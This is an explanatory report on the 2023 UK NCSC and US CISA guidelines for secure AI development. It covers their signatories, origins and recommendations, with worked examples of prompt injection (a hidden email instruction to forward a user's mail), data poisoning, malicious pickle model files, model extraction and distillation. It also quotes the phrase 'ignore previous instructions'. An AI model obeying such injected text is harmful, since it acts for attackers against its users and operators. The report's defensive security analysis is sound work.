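# The 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development from the UK NCSC and US CISA

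## Who wrote the guidelines, for whom, and on what principles

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are voluntary recommendations for building AI systems that resist attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA released the document on 26 November 2023. The NCSC followed the next day with a press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, and an afternoon launch event for 100 guests from industry and government.

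The guidelines run to about 20 pages and group 17 recommendations under four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that a senior US official had described them to reporters as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors. The article also said that the agreement was non-binding and that most of its recommendations were general. Alexandra Brodie, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, wrote that AI companies would face no liability for breaching the guidelines unless they had promised a customer in a contract to follow them. Customers therefore have some leverage, since they can write the guidelines into a purchase agreement.

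### Signatories and contributors

Published totals for the signatories vary, but the safest count comes from the list at the front of the document, which names two lead agencies and 21 partners from 18 countries. The list covers every G7 member but not China. Three of the 23 agencies are American: CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. Estonia, Japan and Poland supplied two each, and the other 14 countries supplied one each: the UK, Australia, Canada, Chile, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore and South Korea.

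Most of the other totals are right, but they count different things. CISA's announcement gives 23 because it includes the two lead agencies. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in May 2024, gives 18 because it counts countries. DSIT's later *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* gives 19 "international partners", which matches the number of partner agencies outside both the UK and the US. The NCSC's press release announces 21 partners but mistakenly leaves Poland's digital ministry off its list of signatories, so the list has only 22 agencies, including the two leads.

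The partner agencies "co-sealed" the guidelines, which means they added their names and logos to guidance that another agency had led. Co-sealing is an endorsement with no legal effect. Parliaments don't ratify the text, and agencies take on no duty to enforce it. It does help a document reach more readers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), for instance, posted its own copy on 27 November. CISA had been gathering larger groups of co-sealers all year. In April 2023, ten agencies put their names to a paper on software security, which CISA called a record for itself. The October update of that paper had 18 agencies behind it, by CISA's count, and the AI guidelines had 23.

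Companies contributed to the guidelines but did not co-seal them. The document lists 17 contributing organisations, 11 of them companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some press coverage confused contributors with co-sealers. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed and co-sealed the text.

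Amazon is not among the 17 contributors named in the copy that the FBI posted on 28 November, but Brodie counted 19 contributors, including Amazon, and ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* also named the company. The agencies probably changed the list soon after the launch. It changed again later. NCSC and CISA's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), a Chinese translation on an Australian government site, lists 16 contributors and omits Inflection. More importantly, the acknowledgements give only names, so nobody outside the process can tell how far the AI developers shaped advice that partly concerns their own conduct.

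### Origins

In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the NCSC, drew on the history of the internet in a speech on AI at Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London (Cameron, 2023, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*). In the 1990s, most people assumed that internet users would behave responsibly, and few of those building the technology worried about security. Criminals and hostile states still exploit some of the weaknesses from that time. Cameron saw AI heading the same way and warned against relying on retrofitting security later. Cameron also argued that individual users should not carry the risk alone.

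CISA had reached a similar position about software in general. On 13 April 2023, it published a paper on "secure by design" with agencies from six other countries, including the UK, announced in *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023). Under this approach, a product's maker builds in security from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security. The principles were voluntary, but Axios reported in *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) that observers saw them as a first step in the Biden administration's push to make software companies liable for vulnerabilities in their products.

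The October 2023 update of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* extended the principles to makers of AI software and models, and acknowledged that some of the practices might need to be modified for AI. The guidelines, published the following month, consist largely of those modifications.

The third source was diplomatic. The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, according to TechRepublic. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC policy official who signs as Claire W wrote that the summit had stressed a secure-by-design approach. The post grouped the guidelines with three other recent initiatives: the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made to the White House, and President Biden's executive order of October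 2023. It also committed the NCSC and CISA to reviewing the guidelines regularly.

The Bletchley summit, though, was about "frontier" AI, the most advanced models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks for discussion there. The guidelines cover every machine-learning system, including a bank's fraud detector or a shop's recommendation engine.

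### Why AI needed guidance of its own

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning, which they define as software containing models that find patterns in data without a person programming the rules, and that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. The definition excludes systems that follow hand-written rules.

A machine-learning system has all the weaknesses of other software, so someone can steal an administrator's password or break into an unpatched server. NCSC and CISA said they went beyond existing advice on these weaknesses because AI was developing so quickly that security could easily come second, and because AI systems also had a new type of vulnerability.

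The guidelines use "adversarial machine learning" as the general term for attacks on the new vulnerabilities. It covers the exploitation of weaknesses in any part of a machine-learning system, including its hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. An attacker might use such a weakness to make a model perform badly, take actions the system should not allow, or extract sensitive information about the model. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign that a human driver would still recognize may cause a car's image classifier to mistake it for something else.

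Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a language model's input to make it follow their instructions. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and answers email. An outsider sends a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address. The user sees nothing odd, and the assistant may comply. The attack can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text and has no reliable way to distinguish which to obey.

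In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data or user feedback to make the model behave as they want. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections is easy to poison. A spammer can open a few thousand accounts, send messages to them, and mark those messages as "not spam" until the filter lets similar messages through to everyone.

The attacker doesn't need a bug in the usual sense in either example. The code for the email assistant and the spam filter may run exactly as the programmers intended, so there is no faulty line to patch. This is the best argument for separate guidance, but the agencies make it very briefly, introducing both prompt injection and data poisoning in one sentence with no worked example of either.

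### Three priorities

The guidelines adopt three priorities from the secure-by-design papers. Makers should take ownership of security outcomes for their customers, embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and organise their leadership so that security is a top business priority. The guidelines add little explanation of these priorities, but the October 2023 paper from CISA and its partners explains them at length.

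Ownership of outcomes means that a company judges itself by whether its customers get hacked, not by how much it spent on security. The paper's main criticism is of "hardening guides", the lists of settings that a customer must change, at its own expense, before a product is safe. Customers often lack the time and expertise for this, and millions of them repeat the same work. The paper recommends that makers ship products with the safe settings already on, at no extra charge, much as carmakers fit seat belts. Such products are "secure by default", meaning that their settings protect against common threats unless the user changes them.

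For transparency, the paper calls on companies to publish complete and accurate records of the vulnerabilities in their products, and to share what they learn from customers' use, such as how many customers have adopted strong authentication. It cautions against treating a long list of published vulnerabilities as a bad sign, since a company that tests its code thoroughly will find more of them. The paper gives priority to leadership because engineers may know what is wrong with a product, but senior executives decide whether fixing it comes before the next feature. It therefore recommends regular meetings with executives on security, and rewards for the teams that do it well.

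NCSC and CISA accept that making systems secure by design takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. They argue that it avoids expensive redesigns later, but give no figures. The October paper is more open about the limits, acknowledging that smaller companies may struggle with many of the suggestions and that products that are secure by design will still have vulnerabilities.

### Who answers for whom

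The guidelines define a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The provider is responsible for the data, algorithms, design, deployment and maintenance. The user supplies inputs and receives outputs.

NCSC and CISA knew that this two-part scheme was already out of date for many products. A bank, for example, might build a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. The bank is then both a provider to its customers and a user of the developer's model, and it probably cannot see how the model was trained or what weaknesses it has. In the guidelines, NCSC and CISA count such a company as a user, along with the people who type in the questions, and say that both kinds of user usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks.

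Under the guidelines, providers of AI components should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. They should build in protections where possible and make the most secure option the default. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell downstream users what risk they and their own customers are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely. In the bank example, a developer that cannot rule out prompt injection should tell the bank so, and might advise it never to let the chatbot move money without a human's approval.

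The rule sensibly puts the burden on whoever is best placed to carry it. But it is easy to satisfy on paper, because the provider decides which risks it "cannot" mitigate and the guidelines set no test for that decision. A developer that finds a protection expensive could issue a warning instead, and the bank could pass the warning on to its customers. Under the guidelines, providers should also treat AI security risks as critical wherever a compromise could cause, among other things, physical or reputational damage, serious loss of business operations, or a leak of confidential information. Read literally, this covers most systems that a business would want to secure.

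The company upstream also bears the most responsibility under the rule, which is in some tension with the intended readership. The agencies wrote primarily for providers that use "models hosted by an organisation" or that reach a model through an external application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The first phrase could include a developer running its own model, but the typical reader seems to be someone like the bank. Data scientists, managers and the people who sign off on risk are a secondary audience, and the agencies acknowledge that not every recommendation will suit every organisation.

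### Security and safety

NCSC and CISA call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. Cameron had said much the same in June. The reasoning is that if an outsider can alter a model's training data or feed it instructions, earlier findings that the model was safe or fair no longer hold.

Security is necessary for safety but does not guarantee it. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because an attacker poisoned its data, that is a security failure, but it could also recommend the same dose because it learned badly from data nobody had tampered with, a safety failure that perfect security would not prevent. The guidelines address security failures. They tell providers to release a system only after a security evaluation, and the same sentence puts tests for safety and fairness out of scope.

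The agencies did not keep strictly within that boundary. They ask providers to prevent malicious use of their systems, to consider how well they can align and interpret a model's outputs when choosing a model, and to protect any internal records of a model's "potentially unsafe capabilities". The reading list also includes a survey of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco.

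## What the guidelines ask for in design and development

Eight of the 17 recommendations apply before a system goes live, four in design and four in development. Most describe a provider that already complies, in sentences beginning "You understand" or "You document". A provider can use the text as a checklist, but very few items include a threshold for deciding whether it has done enough.

### Staff awareness and threat modelling

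Under the first design recommendation, system owners and senior leaders should understand the threats to AI and the defences against them. Data scientists and developers should keep up with new attacks, train in secure coding, and help those who sign off on risks make informed decisions. Users should also get guidance, for example in the security training staff already take.

This guidance is meant to prevent a team from building in a weakness that none of its members have heard of. General security experience may not be enough. In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals with a background in web applications misunderstand prompt injection, and that some courses on building AI systems still leave it out.

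The second recommendation is to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. Providers should assess how the system, its users, the organisation and wider society would be affected if an attacker compromised an AI component or the component behaved unexpectedly, and record their decisions. Sensitive data makes a system a more attractive target. NCSC and CISA also expect some threats to grow as AI systems become more valuable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

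The advice on system design and on model choice both refer back to the threat model, so a provider that skips threat modelling has little basis for the rest. The agencies supply no method for it, but in their notes they refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The NCSC gave more concrete interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to review an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, and to choose extra controls based on the results.

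### Deciding whether and how to use AI

The third recommendation, on designing for security as well as function and performance, is the longest of the eight. It starts with whether AI suits the task. For example, a shop that wants to tell customers where their parcels are can look up tracking numbers with ordinary software, and a language model would add little while giving attackers a new way in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and CISA co-wrote, goes further and suggests that organisations consider cutting low-value tasks instead of automating them.

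A provider that decides to use AI can train a new model, adapt an existing one or use a supplier's model through an API. Training a model requires protecting a large dataset. If the provider downloads a model, the file may be malicious. Using an API sends data outside the company and makes the provider's security depend on the supplier's, so NCSC and CISA call for due diligence on the supplier's security. They also suggest controls on what leaves the company, such as making users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information. They don't list the evidence a provider should demand from a supplier, though such a list would have helped small companies most.

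### Model files as untrusted code

A downloaded model can contain code as well as numbers. NCSC and CISA tell providers to treat it as untrusted third-party code, scan it, and isolate it in a sandbox, an environment from which a program cannot reach the company's other systems.

The reason is clearest with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. These instructions can import and call almost any Python function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one instruction imports the function that runs operating-system commands and a later one calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, before anyone queries the model. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for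 sharing models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these files steal credentials and others give the attacker remote control of the machine.

Other formats can carry code too. The guidelines cite a demonstration against TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, in which the malicious code is in a "Lambda layer", a part of the model that can hold a custom function.

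Safer formats were available when the guidelines came out. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only the model's weights, so the file contains no code to execute. NCSC and CISA don't mention such formats and say only that a provider should check whether a software library has controls against loading untrusted models.

Pickle is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the difference doesn't show that pickle use has fallen.

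Scanning is the weaker half of the agencies' advice. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of a new attack they had discovered. "Restricted loaders" are stricter because they refuse any function that is not on an approved list, but they also block legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, could not open.

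Scanners may get better. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their own benchmark and wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless ones, though attackers have had little time to adapt to it. Isolation helps even when a scan misses malicious code, because the code has little to steal in a sandbox with no passwords or network connection.

### Least privilege and limits on actions

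Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs. The guidelines apply this principle to an AI system's functions. They also ask providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, and to include fail-safes outside the AI if necessary.

Least privilege and action limits overlap but serve different purposes. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege would restrict the bot to that person's calendar. An action limit might then let it propose a meeting but not delete one.

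The same recommendation includes several smaller measures that limit what an attacker can learn or do. Systems should give useful outputs without unnecessary detail. For instance, an image classifier that reports its exact confidence lets an attacker measure whether each small change to a picture brings it closer to fooling the system. Users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities after being told the risk. Developers should follow the secure practices they use for other software and, where plausible, use programming languages that rule out known types of flaw.

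The limits on actions are easy to miss in such a long list. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, includes least privilege and scanning third-party code but omits action limits and sandboxing.

NCSC and CISA also don't show how to arrange a system so that the limits hold, which was a common gap. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) found no guidance on secure architecture in any of the 42 AI-related documents they selected from organisations that developers often consult. The NCSC and CISA were among the 20 organisations considered, but the paper doesn't say whether the 2023 guidelines were examined. The researchers had to draw their own list of architectural measures from academic papers. It includes a switch that turns an AI component's decisions into suggestions for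 a person to review.

### Choosing a model

In the fourth design recommendation, NCSC and CISA give an unranked list of factors a provider should weigh when choosing a model. These include the model's complexity, its fit to the task, the quality and sensitivity of its training data, and the origin of its components. The list also includes protective techniques such as adversarial training, in which developers add examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them. Providers should revisit the choice as research advances.

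The guidelines mention debugging, audit and regulatory compliance as possible benefits of simpler models that people can interpret more easily. Such models can also help with security. Suppose fraudsters have poisoned the data behind a bank's fraud detector so that any payment with a certain reference goes through. If the detector is a short decision tree, an analyst can read its branches and may notice the strange rule. In a neural network, the same rule is spread across millions of weights that nobody can read directly. But the decision tree may also catch less fraud, and the guidelines don't help developers decide how much accuracy to give up.

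A company that rents its model can act on only part of this list. It can't change the architecture or retrain the model against attacks, but it can choose its supplier or run a smaller model itself instead.

### Suppliers, components and records

The development recommendations begin with the supply chain. Providers should hold AI suppliers to the same standards they apply to other software, get components from verified sources, and be ready to switch to an alternative if a mission-critical system no longer meets their security criteria. Switching language models takes preparation because a new model may respond differently to the same prompts.

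NCSC and CISA recommend a framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) for tracking where components come from, but barely explain it. SLSA defines levels of assurance about how a supplier builds software. At the lowest level that offers any assurance, the supplier provides a record of how it produced a file. Higher levels require the build service to sign that record and protect the build against tampering. A customer can then check that the file came from the supplier's build process and that nobody swapped it on the way. SLSA can't show that the code is good or that a model's training data was clean.

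A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, usually with their versions and suppliers. When a researcher finds a flaw in a popular library, a company with SBOMs can search them for that library instead of inspecting every product by hand. But a list that covers only software won't show which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. Schneider and colleagues recommend a registry that also covers training data.

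The guidelines list software bills of materials (SBOMs) under documentation, along with model cards and data cards. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits, and a data card does the same for a dataset. The guidelines also ask providers to document their system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), guardrails, likely failures, how long to keep data, and how often to review the system. These records are most useful after an incident, when a team needs to know what changed and which other systems share the problem.

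### Assets and technical debt

NCSC and CISA count prompts, logs, user feedback and internal assessments as assets, along with models and software. They use the term for anything that cost a lot to make or would help an attacker. A system prompt may reveal which tools an assistant can use and which rules it should follow, and anyone who can edit the prompt can change the assistant's behaviour without touching its code. Logs may contain whatever customers typed, including addresses and medical details. An attacker can use an assessment of a model's failures to decide where to start.

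Providers should therefore know where these assets are, control access to them, track versions, and be able to restore a good copy after an attack. They should also handle AI-generated content according to the sensitivity of what went into it. For example, a summary of a confidential contract needs the same protection as the contract.

The last development recommendation is about technical debt, the problems that engineering shortcuts cause later. A team might put a password directly into a script to meet a launch date, then forget it is there. NCSC and CISA accept that some debt is reasonable if the team tracks it, but they expect AI projects to carry a lot because development is fast and the field lacks settled protocols and interfaces. Schneider and colleagues list typical symptoms, including poorly structured code and large amounts of "glue code" that joins incompatible parts. Such code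 is hard to test, so security flaws can stay hidden in it. NCSC and CISA also want plans to cover how to retire a system and how to avoid passing its risks on to similar ones.

### An illustration: the refund assistant

The following example is invented. An online shop builds a customer-support assistant on a language model that it rents through an API. The assistant can answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's threat model might begin like this:

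| Source of the threat | What could happen | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Persuades the assistant to refund an order that doesn't qualify | Refund checks outside the model |
| Stranger | Hides instructions in a product review that the assistant reads | No refund access while it reads reviews |
| Thief | Copies the shop's API key and runs up its bill | Key kept off customers' devices, with a spending limit |
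| Breach at the supplier | Exposes stored conversations | Less data sent, and a short storage period in the contract |
| No attacker | The model misreads the returns policy | The same refund checks, plus staff review of a sample |

To answer a question about a late parcel, the model needs only the customer's message, the item and the delivery status. The shop's software therefore removes the customer's name, home address and card number from the order record before sending anything to the supplier. Customers may still type personal details into the chat, so the shop warns them not to. Before signing the contract, the shop asks how long the supplier keeps messages, who can read them, and whether the supplier trains on them.

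The assistant has no direct access to the payment system. It can only send a request, such as "refund £30 on order 4417", to a small conventional program. The program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the item qualifies for a refund, and that the shop has not already refunded it. It returns money only to the card used for the order. It also limits refunds to £50 per customer per month and £2,000 a day across the shop, and passes any request that would exceed either limit to staff.

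The program doesn't take the conversation as input, so nothing written there can change the cap. Someone with complete control of the assistant could take at most £2,000 a day, and would need at least 40 customer accounts with qualifying orders to reach that limit. If the shop had put the cap in the system prompt instead, the model might fail to follow it.

The checks have to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar support system that keeps relying on old authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises a scheduling component. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

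The shop records the model and version, the system prompt and each change to it, the data it sends to the supplier, the refund limits and who may change them, and the failures it expects. It keeps a software bill of materials (SBOM) for its own software and asks the supplier for a model card. If it launches with one API key shared between testing and live service, it logs that as technical debt with a date for fixing it.

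### What prompt injection did to the advice on inputs

NCSC and CISA also tell providers to apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs". Sanitising an input means removing or neutralising dangerous content before the system processes it. The shop might, for instance, block any message containing the words "ignore previous instructions".

This kind of advice has worked well against older flaws such as SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into one of these commands, the visitor can type a command of their own. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate so that the database never runs the text. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier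 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published a post in which David C argued against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. A language model processes instructions and outside text in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it has no equivalent of a parameterised query. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little access tricks into using its greater access on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argued that with language models they can only reduce the risk and the damage.

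Filtering therefore has a smaller role. David C accepted that some techniques, such as marking outside text as data, make attacks harder, but he warned against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. The shop's filter would miss a customer who writes that a manager has already approved the refund. David C also advised buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

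David C's objection applies to text that a language model processes in use. The 2023 advice on sanitisation also covers training data and user feedback, which a provider can inspect before training the model on them. These checks won't catch every poisoned example, but the objection doesn't make them less worthwhile.

NCSC and CISA recommended restricting a system's actions in 2023, but they didn't prioritize this over filtering. David C's post gave stronger advice. He wanted designers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, like the shop's refund program. David C also endorsed a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's message, the assistant could do only what the customer could do on the shop's returns page. Once it read a stranger's product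 review, it would lose access to refunds altogether.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend sanitisation and prompt-injection filters, but say that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also recommend minimal permissions and human approval, and warn against using agents for anything other than low-risk tasks. In August the NCSC advised against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, as Mascellino reported, and recommended short-lived credentials limited to the task. It plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

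Limits on actions don't solve everything either. The refund cap protects the shop's money but not its customers' privacy. If the assistant can read every customer's orders, an attacker may get it to reveal someone else's. The shop can fix that by restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. An email assistant is harder to restrict because it has to read both private messages and messages from strangers to be useful, and it would lose much of its value if it couldn't send mail. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

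## What the guidelines ask for in deployment and operation

The other nine recommendations, five on deployment and four on operation and maintenance, apply once a provider has a working model or system to protect. NCSC and CISA give them about two-thirds as much space as the eight on design and development, although most of a system's life comes after launch.

### Two ways to steal a model

The first deployment recommendation is that providers secure their infrastructure by controlling access to their APIs, models, data and training pipelines, and by keeping sensitive code and data in separate environments. This applies to research and development as well as to live systems. A researcher's test server may hold the same model as the public service but have weaker passwords and more people logged in.

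The second recommendation is to protect the model continuously. An attacker can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, or query the live service and use the answers to imitate the model or reconstruct some of its training data. NCSC and CISA recommend standard cyber security measures against direct access, and controls on the query interface to detect and prevent attempts to extract confidential information.

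Theft of the weights is usually worse than imitation of the model through queries. The thief has the exact model, can run it without the provider's safeguards, and can keep it after the provider discovers the break-in. An imitator gets only an approximation, and the provider may notice the queries.

Standard security may be enough for a shop's recommendation engine, but probably not for an advanced model that a foreign state wants. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and a priority target for intelligence services. The experts they consulted put two hardware protections among the ten most important priorities in AI security, but the guidelines mention neither. One keeps weights in a sealed-off area of the hardware while the model runs, and the other is a tamper-resistant module for safeguarding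 them.

### Copying a model through its answers

NCSC and CISA cite a 2016 paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, as their evidence that attackers can extract a model by querying it. The researchers attacked services from Amazon and BigML that trained models for customers and answered queries to them. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so they stole nothing from other customers. In one test on Amazon's service, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model trained on images of digits. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

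The attack used school algebra. The simplest version of this kind of model, a logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. If the service reports a confidence *p*, the attacker can recover the total by calculating ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A loan model that uses just income and debt has three unknowns, so an attacker can normally recover it completely with three queries.

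The obvious defence, returning only the decision without the confidence, makes extraction slower and more expensive but does not prevent it. Under this restriction, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries but still copied models with over 99% agreement. The added difficulty supports the guidelines' design advice against revealing unnecessary detail.

Attackers can't solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. Instead, they use distillation, training their own model on the other model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack of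 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and attributed them to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In a joint September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. These attributions all come from the targeted companies or the US government.

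Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But detection is hard because each query may look plausible by itself, and a provider has to look for a pattern across many requests, as Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number that a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

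*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of defences, and its results are discouraging. It tested ten defences and six attacks. Two query detectors recognised an attack that built its questions from templates and follow-ups, but mostly couldn't tell ordinary traffic from an attack that took its questions from a fixed pool. Defences that altered the model's answers to make them worse training material weakened some attacks but barely affected others. Hidden signals put in the answers to identify a copy later often didn't survive training.

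The benchmark used openly available models and mostly 1,000 queries per attack, far fewer than in the campaigns Anthropic described. Its query detectors had only the text of the queries, whereas providers can also look at accounts and payments. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt how widely that works, and customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers. The agencies' advisory also says that Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

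Language model providers therefore cannot promise to "detect and prevent" copying. They can make it slower and more expensive, but *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that as attacks become more efficient, some may finish before any defence engages.

### Hashes and signatures

An attacker might alter a model instead of copying it, so NCSC and CISA tell providers to calculate and share cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as they have trained the model.

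A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Suppose a publisher posts a model file and its hash. A buyer downloads the file, runs SHA-256 on it, and compares the result with the published string. If someone has changed even one byte of a 10-gigabyte file, the two strings will differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

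A matching hash proves that the buyer has the file the publisher hashed, but not that the model is harmless. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the publisher will have hashed a poisoned model, and the buyer's copy will still match. The same is true if someone tampered with the file before the publisher calculated the hash, which is a good reason to calculate it as soon as training ends. The guidelines also cover checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training.

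An attacker who breaks into the publisher's website can replace both the file and its hash. A digital signature lets buyers detect the swap. The publisher signs the hash with a secret private key, and buyers check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can't make a valid signature for an altered file without stealing the private key, so NCSC and CISA stress good key management and refer readers to NCSC advice on it.

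None of this helps a company that rents its model through an API, because the company never receives the model file. It has to trust that the supplier is running the advertised model. Such companies are among the guidelines' main readers, but NCSC and CISA don't suggest another check for them.

### Privacy guarantees and their cost

An attacker may want the training data more than the model. Copying a model can expose that data, since some models store parts of it. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying kernel logistic regression models revealed significant information about individual training examples. NCSC and CISA say that applications with very sensitive data may need theoretical guarantees, which can be "difficult or expensive to apply". They name differential privacy and homomorphic encryption as example techniques but don't explain either.

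Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. In the basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so someone who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether a particular patient's record was in the data. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups. The technique protects individual records, but an attacker can still copy what the model does.

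Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A hospital could send an encrypted scan to an AI service and get back an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital could read. This takes far more computing power than working on unencrypted data, so it is impractical for many large models. It also conflicts with the guidelines' later advice on monitoring inputs, because a provider can't screen a query for attacks without reading it. NCSC and CISA leave providers to decide based on their use case and threat model.

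### Testing before release, and safe settings

The guidelines ask providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking or red teaming. A security benchmark runs a standard set of attacks and produces a score that the provider can compare between versions. Red teamers act as attackers and try whatever they think might work. For the shop's refund assistant, they might spend a week trying to get refunds on orders that don't qualify. The reading list includes six open-source testing projects, among them IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit.

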